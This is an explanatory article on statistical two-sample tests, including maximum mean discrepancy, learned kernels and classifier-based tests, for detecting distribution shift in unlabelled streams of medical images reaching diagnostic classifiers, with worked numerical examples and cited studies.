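# Two-sample tests for detecting shift in streams of clinical images

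## Why hospitals compare batches of images when labels are missing

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution, meaning the same range of cases in the same proportions. Hospitals and makers of medical software can use these tests to monitor the images that reach a diagnostic classifier in use. They compare recent images with an older, trusted set and look for a systematic difference, or shift. The main appeal of this comparison is that it needs no diagnoses. Checking the classifier's answers directly requires correct diagnoses, which in medicine are slow and expensive to obtain and sometimes never become available.

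### Where the correct answers come from

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a chest radiograph classifier with images from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The classifier gives each image 14 scores, one for each finding, such as pneumonia. A hospital that ran such a model every day would like to know each month how often it was right, which requires labels, the correct answers for those images. Kore and colleagues point out that a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months to emerge, and that paying people to annotate images regularly can cost too much.

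Labelling images takes a lot of work. In the LungIMPACT randomized trial of chest X-ray software, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, readings were discordant for 28,261 radiographs, about 30% of the total. Reviewers examined 26,505 of them and left the other 1,756 because these fell into less serious categories in which the team had already reached its limit of 1,000 reviews. Few hospitals could do this routinely. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used a stricter standard, confirming findings with a CT scan taken within 14 days of the radiograph, or within 2 days for conditions that change fast, such as a collapsed lung. Labels of this kind are even scarcer, because they exist only for patients who have had a CT scan.

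Large-scale monitoring therefore often relies on labels that software extracts from radiologists' written reports. Kore and colleagues took their labels from one such program, CheXpert. The accuracy of these labels depends heavily on the finding. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-read 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs with reports. The radiologists confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the report-derived labels identified only 14 of them. In 55 of the 1,066 misses, the report explicitly denied the finding. In the others, the report didn't mention it, and the labelling rule counts an unmentioned finding as absent. This is an extreme case, since these were hospital inpatients and a radiologist with an acute question to answer may not note a heart that has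 been large for years. Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), an older comparison on 1,000 studies, found that the findings software extracted from reports amounted to 55.6% of those that radiologists saw on the images.

Software can also misread a clear report. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from a public dataset also named CheXpert. At least one radiologist rejected the published label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of those. The sample was small and stratified, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

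A hospital could tolerate such errors if they stayed constant, because it could still compare one month with the next. Errors that change with the mix of patients are worse. Kore and colleagues cite earlier research that found more negative language in the clinical notes of obese patients. If the share of obese patients rose, the automatic labels might become less accurate. That could make the classifier's performance appear to change when it had not, or hide a real change. Where software reports "normal" radiographs on its own, there is no radiologist's report to take labels from. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists in such cases report a random selection of the images the software had passed as normal.

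### Reference set, incoming batch and four kinds of shift

Images, unlike their labels, are available the same day, so a hospital can compare two groups of them. The reference set contains images that represent either the conditions under which the manufacturer validated the classifier or an earlier period. The incoming batch contains recent, unlabelled images, and is also called a window when it is defined by a stretch of time, such as the last 30 days. (Papers often call the two groups "source" and "target".) A fixed reference set from the validation study preserves the original conditions for comparison, whereas one that moves forward with the calendar follows any slow change and may never differ much from the present batch.

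Here X is an image, Y is its correct label, and P(X, Y) is how often each combination occurs. A shift is any change in P(X, Y) between the reference set and the incoming batch. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts these changes into five types, according to which link between patient, image and label has changed. Four kinds are enough for monitoring.

Acquisition shift is a change in how a hospital makes its images, such as a new scanner, protocol or software version. Castro and colleagues imagine a team that trains a prostate cancer model on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine (the tesla measures the strength of the magnet) and then gives the model to clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines.

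Prevalence shift is a change in how common diseases or findings are (a change in P(Y)). Prevalence can differ greatly between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

Subgroup shift is a change in the mix of patients or image types when the reference set already contains all of them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Its makers validate it on both good and bad images from many hospitals, but it is then used mostly in hospitals with lower-quality imaging.

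Concept shift is a change in the relation between image and correct label, P(Y | X). In an example from Castro and colleagues, two centres may grade the same disease on slightly different scales, so that the same scan gets a different label at each. If nothing else changes, the distribution of images stays the same, so no test on unlabelled images can detect the shift, however many images the hospital collects. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines its test for concept shift on both images and labels.

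The kinds of shift overlap. If the men in the 3-tesla study were also younger than the clinic's patients, two shifts occur at once. The same cause can also count as different kinds of shift depending on the reference set. Blurred photographs from a new camera are a subgroup shift if the reference set has plenty of blurred photographs, but they are new to the classifier if the reference set has none.

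### Why one image at a time is not enough

Many safety checks examine images one at a time and flag any that seem unlike the reference set, which is called out-of-distribution detection. These checks are useful because a single unreadable image can produce a confident wrong answer. But they fail on subgroup shift, because each image can still look normal when the mix of images has changed. In the retinal dataset of Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, for example, 40% of the training images were graded "adequate", the lowest of the three quality grades the researchers accepted. If one clinic begins to send only adequate images, each one resembles two fifths of the reference set, and only the batch as a whole is unusual.

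Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a per-image detector called ODIN on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. ODIN relies on how confident a classifier is in its top answer, and they set its threshold so that 95% of reference images would pass. When the reference set had no fives and the incoming images were all fives, the detector flagged 80% of them. When they put the fives back into the reference set and repeated the test, it flagged 4%, no more than the 5% of ordinary images that the threshold flags by design. The detector failed because each five was a normal digit and only the mix of digits had changed. Digits are a toy problem, but the same failure can happen with any kind of image.

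An alarm about a single image calls for a different response from an alarm about the whole stream. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024), an outlying image casts doubt on the prediction for that image, while a shift in the stream is a reason to intervene on the model, for instance by retraining or withdrawing it.

### The vocabulary of testing

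Suppose someone grades ten incoming retinal photographs by eye and finds that seven are merely adequate. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so each photograph still has a 40% chance of being merely adequate. Under that hypothesis, seven or more of the ten would be merely adequate 5.5% of the time. This figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. It is often misread as the probability that nothing has changed.

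The significance level is the threshold, fixed in advance, at or below which a p-value counts as an alarm. Researchers usually set it at 5%, as Koch, Baumgartner and Berens did. Seven adequate images out of ten give a p-value just above 5% and raise no alarm, while eight give 1.2% and do. The significance level is also the maximum false-alarm rate, which is how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Here the actual rate is 1.2%, because no count out of ten gives a p-value between 1.2% and 5%.

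Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when a shift of a given kind is present. If the clinic's share of adequate images has risen from 40% to 60%, a batch of ten will contain the eight or more adequate images needed to raise an alarm only 17% of the time. With a batch of 100, the alarm is raised at 49 adequate images and the power is about 99%. The absence of an alarm therefore means little unless the power is known, and power depends on the size of the shift as well as the number of images.

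No such simple calculation exists for tests on real images, so researchers estimate power and the false-alarm rate by repetition. They draw many pairs of samples from a large archive, run the test on each pair and count the alarms. They estimate power, which many papers call the detection rate, as the fraction of alarms among pairs with a deliberate shift between them, and the false-alarm rate as the fraction among pairs drawn only from the reference distribution.

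### From pixels to a decision

In practice, nobody labels the images as they arrive. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens stress that the attribute that matters is often one that nobody has measured or even identified. The hospital does have the pixels, but a 512 by 512 retinal photograph contains 262,144 of them, and classical tests work poorly in so many dimensions. The methods that work differ considerably in detail but follow one pattern.

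1. Reduce each image to a short list of numbers, its representation. Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and learns to rebuild it from the compressed form, which left 512 numbers per radiograph. Alternatively they took the 14 scores of the diagnostic model itself.
2. Compute a single statistic for how far the two sets lie apart. It may come from average similarities within and between the sets, as in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), or from the success of a second model that learns to tell reference images from incoming ones.
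3. Decide whether the statistic is larger than chance would produce. A permutation test does this by shuffling which images belong to which set and recomputing the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

Some methods train a network on the incoming images as part of the first step. The network can pick up accidental features of its training images and so lead the test to find a difference where there is none. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens therefore split both sets of images and run the test only on those that were not used to train the network.

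When an alarm prompts an investigation, Kore and colleagues suggest, a hospital could pay for labelling only then. Dolin and colleagues make the follow-up a separate hypothesis test. Its null hypothesis is that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the classifier's performance in the reference period, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest drop that clinicians will tolerate. This test needs labels, but only for enough images to measure the drop.

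### What "worse" means

Performance has several measures, and a heart-size model that Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues trained on their corrected labels can illustrate most of them.

- Sensitivity is the share of truly diseased images that the model flags. Theirs was 0.862, or about 86 enlarged hearts in every 100.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one. At 0.5 the model is guessing; theirs reached 0.853.
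- The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that really are diseased, as a harmonic mean. Their precision of 0.740 and sensitivity of 0.862 give an F1 of 0.796.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better. A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 if the disease is there and 0.64 if it is not.
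- Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, as Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, explain it, 80% of the cases that receive a prediction of 0.8 turn out positive.

One of these measures can change while another stays the same. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the images, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but make calibration much worse. In the retinal data, the model assigned the correct disease grade, out of five, to 89% of the excellent images and 84% of the adequate ones, but its sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer was almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.66. Whether a drift towards adequate images is harmful therefore depends on which measure the hospital has chosen.

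The value of a two-sample test to a hospital depends on how many images it needs and whether its alarms coincide with worse model performance. Kore and colleagues note that collecting 4,000 new chest radiographs may take a large provider days and a smaller one months, and an alarm that comes months late protects few patients. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens warn that an alarm need not mean performance has dropped, so a hospital that pays for labels after every alarm will soon want to know how often it had.

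## Theory: comparing two sets of images with maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities between pairs of images to measure how much two sets differ. If both sets come from the same distribution, an incoming image should resemble the reference images about as much as it resembles the other incoming ones. If the incoming images resemble each other more, their distribution has probably changed. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), and later work builds on their formulas.

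### Similarity scores and average embeddings

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives any pair of images a similarity score. (It must also be positive definite, which means that some list of features exists, possibly an infinite one, whose inner product reproduces the score.) The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between the two images, each written as a list of numbers, and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical images, 0.61 for images one bandwidth apart, and 0.01 for images three bandwidths apart.

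Now hold one image x fixed and let the other argument run over every possible image. The result is a profile of how similar x is to everything else, and this profile is the embedding of x. Averaging the embeddings of all images in a distribution P gives its mean embedding, μ_P. MMD is the distance between μ_P and μ_Q. Its square expands in the same way as (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

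E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is the average similarity between them.

The name comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over a class of smooth functions of an image. The function that attains this maximum is called the witness function. Its value at an image t is proportional to the average similarity of t to P minus its average similarity to Q. After an alarm, a hospital could rank the incoming images by this value and look first at the ones least like the reference set.

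With m reference images and n incoming ones, Gretton and colleagues estimate MMD² without bias by replacing each average with a sample average:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so including those pairs would push the estimate upwards. Without them the estimate can fall slightly below zero, although the true MMD² cannot.

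A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gaussian and Laplace kernels have this property. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) also lists the Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels, and gives the linear kernel as a counterexample. The linear kernel multiplies two images' values entry by entry and adds up the products, so MMD² is the squared distance between the average reference image and the average incoming image. If half the batch came out too dark and half too bright by the same amount, MMD² would be zero because the average would not change.

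The guarantee applies to whole distributions, but a hospital has only samples. Gretton and colleagues show how this limits any two-sample test with an example. In it, 10,000 images are drawn from the reference distribution, and the incoming stream consists of random draws, with replacement, from those images alone. The stream's distribution differs from the reference distribution, yet a batch of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no image twice, and such a batch is an ordinary sample from the reference distribution. So no test has guaranteed power at a fixed batch size without assumptions about the shift.

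### Eight images by hand

Suppose we reduce each image to a single brightness score. The four reference images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the four incoming images score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the bandwidth is 3. The similarity of two images then depends only on the difference between their scores.

| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.946 | 0.801 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 0.249 | 0.135 | 0.066 |

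The reference set has six pairs, three with a gap of 1, two with a gap of 2 and one with a gap of 3. Their average similarity is 0.8410, and the incoming batch has the same average. The 16 pairs with one member from each set have gaps from 1 to 7 and an average similarity of 0.4435. The statistic is therefore 0.8410 + 0.8410 − 2 × 0.4435 = 0.795.

We judge whether 0.795 is large by comparing it with the values chance would produce. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "incoming" are arbitrary, and any other way of assigning them was equally likely. There are 70 ways to choose four images out of eight, so the permutation test computes the statistic 70 times. The 70 values average exactly zero and range from −0.22 to 0.795. Only two labellings reach 0.795, the real one and the one that swaps the two sets. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, which raises an alarm at the 5%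 level.

With four images in each set, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70. Swapping the two sets doesn't change the statistic, so at least two of the 70 labellings always match the observed value. With three images in each set there are only 20 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 and the test can never detect a shift at the 5% level, however large the shift is.

With small samples, swapping two images can also change the test's result. If the images scoring 4 and 5 trade places, the reference scores become 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the incoming scores become 4, 6, 7 and 8. The statistic drops to 0.483, and four of the 70 labellings give a value at least that large. The p-value is therefore 4/70 (0.057), and the test raises no alarm.

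For 50 images a side there are about 10²⁹ labellings, so software samples a few hundred or a few thousand at random. It's good practice to count the real labelling among them, which keeps the p-value above zero. With 999 random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth of 3 in the example came from the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of images in the two sets combined. The eight scores form 28 pairs, and the median distance between the scores in a pair is 3. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the pooled images, so the bandwidth is the same for every labelling and the permutation test remains valid.

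Gretton and colleagues chose the median as a compromise between two extremes. As σ shrinks to zero, each image is similar only to itself, and as σ grows without limit, all images become equally similar. The estimated MMD goes to zero in both cases. Well before the upper extreme, once σ is far larger than the distances between images, the similarity is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², and MMD² reduces to the squared difference between the two means, divided by σ². A wide Gaussian kernel therefore behaves like the linear one and misses many kinds of change.

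The effect appears in the same eight scores if the reference set now holds the middle four and the incoming batch holds the outer four, so that both have a mean of 4.5. The table gives exact p-values, computed from all 70 labellings.

| Reference scores | Incoming scores | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

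A change in the mean is easy to detect at any of these bandwidths. A change in spread gets steadily harder to detect as the bandwidth grows, and the median heuristic is not the best choice for it because the median distance between images reflects their overall scatter, while the shift may be on a finer scale.

Even so, the median heuristic does fairly well in practice. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared it with fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 in simulations with 200 to 2,000 observations. The two extreme bandwidths had noticeably lower power, and the median was about as good as the best fixed value, sometimes better. The false-alarm rate stayed near 5% for every bandwidth. A poor bandwidth therefore makes the test miss more shifts without raising more false alarms, so the mistake is hard to notice in a monitoring system that rarely raises an alarm. Garreau,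 Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, called the heuristic a safe choice in many circumstances but said there was little theoretical understanding of why.

### Why pixel distances say little

A hospital could apply these formulas to raw pixels, but distances become a problem when images have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) gives the average squared distance between an image from P and one from Q as 2s²d + ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖², where d is the number of dimensions, s is the standard deviation in each, and μ_P and μ_Q are the ordinary mean images. The first term grows with d even when the mean images are identical.

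If the 262,144 pixels of a grey-scale retinal photograph varied independently with standard deviation s = 1, the squared distance between two ordinary photographs would be about 524,000 and would vary by about 1,400 from pair to pair. Suppose every incoming photograph also had a bright patch of 1,000 pixels, each one standard deviation above normal. The patch would add an average of 1,000 to the squared distance between an incoming and an ordinary photograph, which is less than the random variation of a single pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces this variation, but the batch has to be large.

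Real pixels are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty. But correlation between neighbouring pixels also makes pixel distance respond strongly to changes that don't matter. For example, moving a radiograph a few pixels sideways changes almost every pixel along an edge, while a small nodule changes very few.

Researchers disagree about whether high dimension is harmful in itself. Gretton and colleagues reported a simulation in which their test improved as they added dimensions, while *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) argues that power falls as dimension grows. Much depends on whether the extra dimensions carry part of the difference between the two sets or only noise. For a given shift, most pixels in a medical image carry only noise.

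In *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an MMD test with 100 incoming images detected 28% of simulated shifts when run on raw pixels and 43% when an autoencoder with random weights first reduced each image to 32 numbers. The images were small digits and photographs, and the gap would probably be wider for full-size radiographs. Studies of medical images therefore usually compute the kernel on a representation of each image rather than on its pixels. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) pass each image through a neural network, keep 32 numbers from its last layer's output, and apply a Gaussian kernel to those.

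### Kernels that a network learns

A Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere, which is a handicap when the shift takes a different form in different regions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate this with two distributions that each consist of nine clusters. The clusters sit in the same places in both, but in one distribution they are round and in the other each is stretched in its own way. No single bandwidth suits all nine. Their remedy is a deep kernel, which contains a neural network φ:

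k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

The network turns each image into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original images. A network can map two different images to identical features, and a kernel on the features alone would then treat them as the same image. Setting the small number ε above zero guards against this, because the kernel then stays characteristic even if training goes badly.

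Training adjusts the network to separate the reference set from the incoming batch. It maximizes the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, because for large samples the power of the test depends almost entirely on that ratio. Maximizing MMD² alone would favor kernels that give large values, even if those values were very noisy.

A deep kernel, like any network trained on the incoming images, can find a difference where there is none. Retraining the network after every shuffle of the permutation test could correct for this, but it would multiply the training time by the number of shuffles. Liu and colleagues instead train the kernel on one part of each set, freeze it and test on the rest.

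They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection meant to replicate it. With 1,000 training images and about 1,000 test images from each, the deep kernel detected a difference in 74% of runs. A Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they had optimized on the training images detected one in 32%.

Gains like this require setting aside images for training, and a hospital may have few. If half of a batch of 200 radiographs is used for training, only 100 are left for the test. According to Liu and colleagues' theory, the best number of training images grows more slowly than the total, so large batches lose a smaller share to training. Roschewitz and colleagues kept to an ordinary Gaussian kernel because a learned kernel has to be trained anew for every batch.

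The training objective is also less settled than the theory suggests. Liu and colleagues found that the ratio gave their deep kernel an average power of 76% over four benchmarks, against 65% for MMD² alone. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, saw no benefit from the ratio and maximized MMD² alone. (Their detection rates on retinal and tissue images were mixed, and belong with the other simulated shifts.)

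### Memory, and a shortcut with random waves

The estimator compares every pair of images, so its running time grows with the square of the number of images. This hardly matters for a fixed kernel on short representations. A thousand images form about half a million pairs, which a laptop can process in moments.

Deep kernels need more memory, because the computation must hold many full images along with the network's intermediate results. Koch and colleagues found that the pairwise terms made 512 by 512 retinal photographs impractical for large samples, so they shrank the images to 96 by 96. This leaves about one pixel in 28, and the loss matters because the disease's early signs are tiny.

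Gretton and colleagues proposed a faster alternative that pairs up the images once, computes the statistic on these separate pairs and averages the results. It needs almost no memory and suits a continuous stream, but it skips most of the comparisons, so the estimate is much noisier. When a hospital waits weeks for a batch, images are scarcer than computing time, so the full estimator is the better choice.

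Random Fourier features keep more of the information. They rely on the fact that a Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(w·(x − y)) over random vectors w, with entries drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 1/σ. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the two images can be separated:

1. Draw D random vectors w.
2. For each image x, compute cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) for every w, which gives a list of 2D numbers.
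3. Average the lists over the reference set, and separately over the incoming batch.
4. Take the squared distance between the two average lists and divide by D. The result approximates MMD², with a slight upward bias because each image's similarity to itself is included.

The amount of computation now grows with the number of images times D, and no step compares one image with another. A hospital can compute the reference lists once and reuse them for every later batch.

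With a finite set of waves, the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic. The test can miss a shift that shows up only at frequencies that weren't drawn, no matter how many images it uses. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) studies this failure and how many features a test needs to avoid it. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025) shows that, for a refined version of the MMD test, random features save computation without statistical loss, provided that D is large enough.

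### The dilution rule

Most shifts affect only part of a batch. For example, one of five X-ray rooms might get a new detector, or one of several clinics might start sending poorer photographs. If a fraction e of the incoming images comes from a new distribution R and the rest from the reference distribution P, the incoming distribution is the mixture Q = (1 − e)P + eR.

Mean embeddings are averages, so they mix in the same proportions: μ_Q = (1 − e)μ_P + eμ_R. Subtracting this from μ_P leaves e(μ_P − μ_R). The distance between the embeddings shrinks by the factor e, and its square by e²:

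MMD²(P, Q) = e² × MMD²(P, R)

Gretton and colleagues show that when nothing has changed, the variance of the estimate with m images in each set is 2/(m(m − 1)) times a constant that depends on the kernel and the images, but not on e. The standard deviation and the alarm threshold therefore fall as 1/m. For the signal, e² × MMD²(P, R), to stay at the same multiple of the threshold as e shrinks, m has to grow as 1/e².

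If a test reliably detects a complete change with 50 images per set, it needs about 1,250 per set when one image in five has changed, because e is 0.2 and 1/e² is 25. It needs 20,000 per set when one image in twenty has changed. By the same rule, 4,000 images per set would reveal a change in about one image in nine.

The rule also applies to changes in mix. In the retinal example, the share of merely adequate photographs rose from 40% to 60%. If the other grades keep their relative proportions, this is the same as replacing a third of the original batch with images from a clinic that sends only adequate ones. Detecting this change takes about nine times as many images as detecting a batch made up entirely of that clinic's images.

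Several assumptions stand behind the arithmetic:

- The changed images are a random part of the batch, and the rest have not changed at all.
- The kernel and its bandwidth stay fixed. A deep kernel trained on the diluted batch has fewer changed images to learn from, so it may do worse than the rule predicts.
- The batch is large enough for the large-sample formulas to hold, which is doubtful at 50 images. A second source of noise appears once a shift is present. It falls only as 1/√m, but it is also proportional to e, so it leads to the same 1/e².
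- Both sets grow together. With m reference and n incoming images, the noise is proportional to 1/m + 1/n.

The test's sensitivity depends on the sizes of the two image sets, m and n, through 1/m + 1/n, which is 1/625 for 1,250 images a side. With an enormous reference set, a batch of about 625 would do as well. With a reference set of 1,000, the batch would have to reach about 1,670. With a reference set of 500, no batch is large enough, because 1/500 already exceeds 1/625. A manufacturer who keeps only a few hundred validation images therefore limits how small a shift anyone can detect later, however many new images are collected.

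Rabanser and colleagues varied the share of altered images in their simulations, which allows a rough check of the rule. With every image altered, their MMD test detected 44% of shifts at 50 incoming images and 60% at 200. With half altered, it needed 200 images to detect 47% and 1,000 to detect 60%, or four to five times as many, close to the rule's prediction of four. With a tenth altered, the test did better than the rule predicts. The rule equates 1,000 such images with 10 fully altered ones, but the test detected 44% of shifts with the former and 29% with the latter. These rates average over shifts of very different kinds and strengths, and for some shifts the percentage did not describe a simple mixture, so close agreement would be partly luck.

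Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking images one at a time may work better when only 10% of a batch is altered. That holds for blurred or corrupted images, because each one looks wrong on its own. Single-image checks don't help with a subgroup shift, where the dilution rule applies in full.

### Independent images, and patients who come back

The permutation test assumes that, if nothing has changed, the images are exchangeable, meaning that every way of dividing them between the two sets is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. Hospital images often violate it because those from a single week share staff, machine settings and season, so they resemble one another more than they resemble a reference set gathered over a year. Testing every week also causes false alarms to accumulate.

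Repeat images of the same patient are the clearest violation. Suppose the eight brightness scores come from four patients with two images each. The reference patients have scores of 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, while the incoming patients have 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Permuting single images gave a p-value of 0.029. But patients are the independent units, and there are only six ways to split four patients into two pairs. The real labelling and its mirror image are two of the six, so with four patients the p-value is 0.33, too high to justify an alarm.

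Shuffling images individually inflates the test's false-alarm rate when patients contribute several images each. Suppose nothing has changed, and four patients with evenly spaced scores contribute two identical images each. One time in three, chance puts the two patients with the darkest images in the same set. The test then gives a p-value of 2/70 and raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is 33% instead of 5%.

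Roschewitz and colleagues faced this problem in a collection of mammograms, where each examination consists of four images, two views of each breast. They used one examination per patient and kept its four images together when drawing samples and shuffling labels. For the same reason, a test on data that include follow-up visits should shuffle labels by whole patient or use only one image of each patient.

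If the reference set and the batch share many patients, the test errs in the opposite direction. The two sets look more alike than independent samples would, so the test raises too few alarms and misses real shifts.

Sample sizes need the same correction. If the four images from each examination were nearly identical, each set in the dilution example would need 1,250 examinations, or 5,000 mammograms, instead of 1,250 images.

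## Theory and benchmarks: classifier-based tests and tests on reduced representations

An MMD test depends on a kernel, which someone has to choose or train. A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) uses an ordinary image classifier instead. If a classifier trained to tell reference images from incoming ones also succeeds on images held out of training, the two sets differ. The idea goes back to at least 2003, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) worked out its statistics and tried it with neural networks.

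### Training a model to tell the two sets apart

1. Label every reference image 0 and every incoming image 1. The labels record only which set an image came from, so nobody has to supply a diagnosis.
2. Shuffle the images and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a model, the domain classifier, to predict the label from the image.
4. Compute its accuracy, the share of held-out images that it assigns to the right set.
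5. Compare the accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve when the two sets are equally large.

As with a deep kernel, only held-out images count.

If the image distribution has not changed, each held-out prediction has a 50% chance of being correct. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy over n held-out images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). At a one-sided 5% level, the test raises an alarm when the accuracy exceeds 0.5 + 1.645/(2√n). With 620 held-out images, that means at least 331 correct predictions, or 53.4%.

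Suppose the domain classifier is right with probability 0.5 + ε on new images. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power is approximately

Φ[(ε√n − 0.822) / √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.822 is half of 1.645. For a power of 80%, the expression in square brackets must equal 0.842. Solving for n gives

n = [(0.822 + 0.842 √(¼ − ε²)) / ε]²

A domain classifier that is right 55% of the time has ε = 0.05, so n is about 24.8², or roughly 620 images from the two sets together.

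| Accuracy on new images | Held-out images needed, both sets together | Smallest changed share of the batch that allows this accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,860 | 4% |
| 55% | 620 | 10% |
| 60% | 150 | 20% |
| 70% | 37 | 40% |

The last column shows why accuracies barely above chance matter. If one incoming image in ten comes from a new source, even a perfect domain classifier can recognize only that tenth. It classifies every reference image and a tenth of the incoming ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 55%. The number of images needed grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the changed share quadruples it, as in the dilution rule for MMD.

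These counts leave out the training images. With an even split between training and testing, 620 held-out images imply 1,240 in total, or 620 from each set. A hospital that compares 500 incoming radiographs with 500 reference ones has 500 left for the test. If the other 500 are enough to train a domain classifier to 55% accuracy, the test's power is about 72%, but they may not be enough when the shift is subtle. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in which a flexible model can pick up more complicated differences but needs more training images, which leaves fewer for the test.

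All images of one patient should be on the same side of the split between training and held-out data, because otherwise the domain classifier can recognize the patient and beat chance when nothing has changed. The held-out data should also contain equal numbers of reference and batch images. If there are four times as many reference images, a model that always predicts "reference" is right 80% of the time.

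### Using the domain classifier's confidence

Accuracy counts all correct classifications equally, regardless of the classifier's confidence. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) instead uses the logit, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "reference" to the probability of "incoming". A "reference" probability of 0.55 gives a logit of 0.2, and 0.9 gives 2.2. The test statistic is the average logit of the held-out reference images minus the average logit of the held-out incoming images.

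A permutation test on the held-out images supplies the threshold. Shuffling the labels leaves the logits unchanged, so it takes almost no time.

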